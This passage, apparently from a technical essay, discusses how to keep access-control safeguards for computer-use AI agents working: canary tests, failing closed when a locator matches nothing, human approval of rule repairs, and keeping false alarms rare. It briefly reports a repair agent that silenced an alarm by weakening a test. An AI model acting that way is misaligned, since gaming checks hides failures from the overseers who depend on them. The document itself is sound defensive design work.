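The check should test what the agent can see, because a locator may match the wrong element. For the Outlook example, the owner could set up a test calendar with an event called "Canary" in July and give a test agent permission to read only June. Every day, a script would open July through AC4A and raise an alarm if "Canary" was visible. This would catch a renamed class, a wrong match and a new element that displays the events differently. A similar script could open an event in June and check that AC4A covers the button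 for saving it, whatever its label.

A test account may see a different version of the page from the real user, because of a language setting or because the site is trying out a new design. The safeguard should therefore also check its rules while the agent works. Rules often match nothing for normal reasons, so the check has to specify when a match is expected. For instance, if a page has a "Start date" field but the "Save" rule matches nothing, the safeguard can pause the agent on that page and alert the owner. AC4A could then keep its open default for headings and logos but fail closed when a rule can't find the button it protects.

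Automatic repairs need human approval, since a repair tool can silence an alarm by weakening the rule, as Lee's repair agent did with a test. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for updating agents' security policies, offers a useful model. An update starts as a copy of the current policy and takes effect only after offline evaluation and review. If it fails, the old policy stays active. That is sensible when the old policy still works, but a page-structure rule that has stopped working protects nothing, so the agent should stay off the page until somebody approves the repair.

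*VEPA* (2026) goes further and lets a language model revise a safeguard's rules after failures in use. A revision takes effect only after automatic checks that it is well formed and doesn't conflict with other rules. The search for revisions also tries to preserve earlier correct decisions. These checks are not enough for locators, because a new locator that points to "Cancel" instead of "Done" could pass both checks. VEPA also learns from reported failures, and a lapsed rule may not produce any.

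A repair tool could add restrictions without approval, but a person would have to approve any change that replaces or removes one. SA-CUA applies the same principle to its final audit, in which a language model reviews the proposed rules and can only remove them, leaving more of the page masked. In one test, the audit removed about one rule per page and eliminated the last six leaks of free text.

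The owner must also keep false alarms rare, or people will learn to ignore them, as they do with flaky tests. Seip and colleagues designed SA-CUA to avoid repeated requests for approval because users start to approve them without reading them. The daily checks pose the same risk. Fifty rules checked every day for six months make about 9,100 checks. If 1% raise a false alarm, perhaps because a page loaded slowly, the owner gets about 91 false alarms and only four to eight real ones.

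Repeating a failed check a few minutes later would remove most of the false alarms. If slow pages occur at random, only about one false alarm in six months would remain. A lapsed locator normally fails every time, so the second check would miss very few of them.
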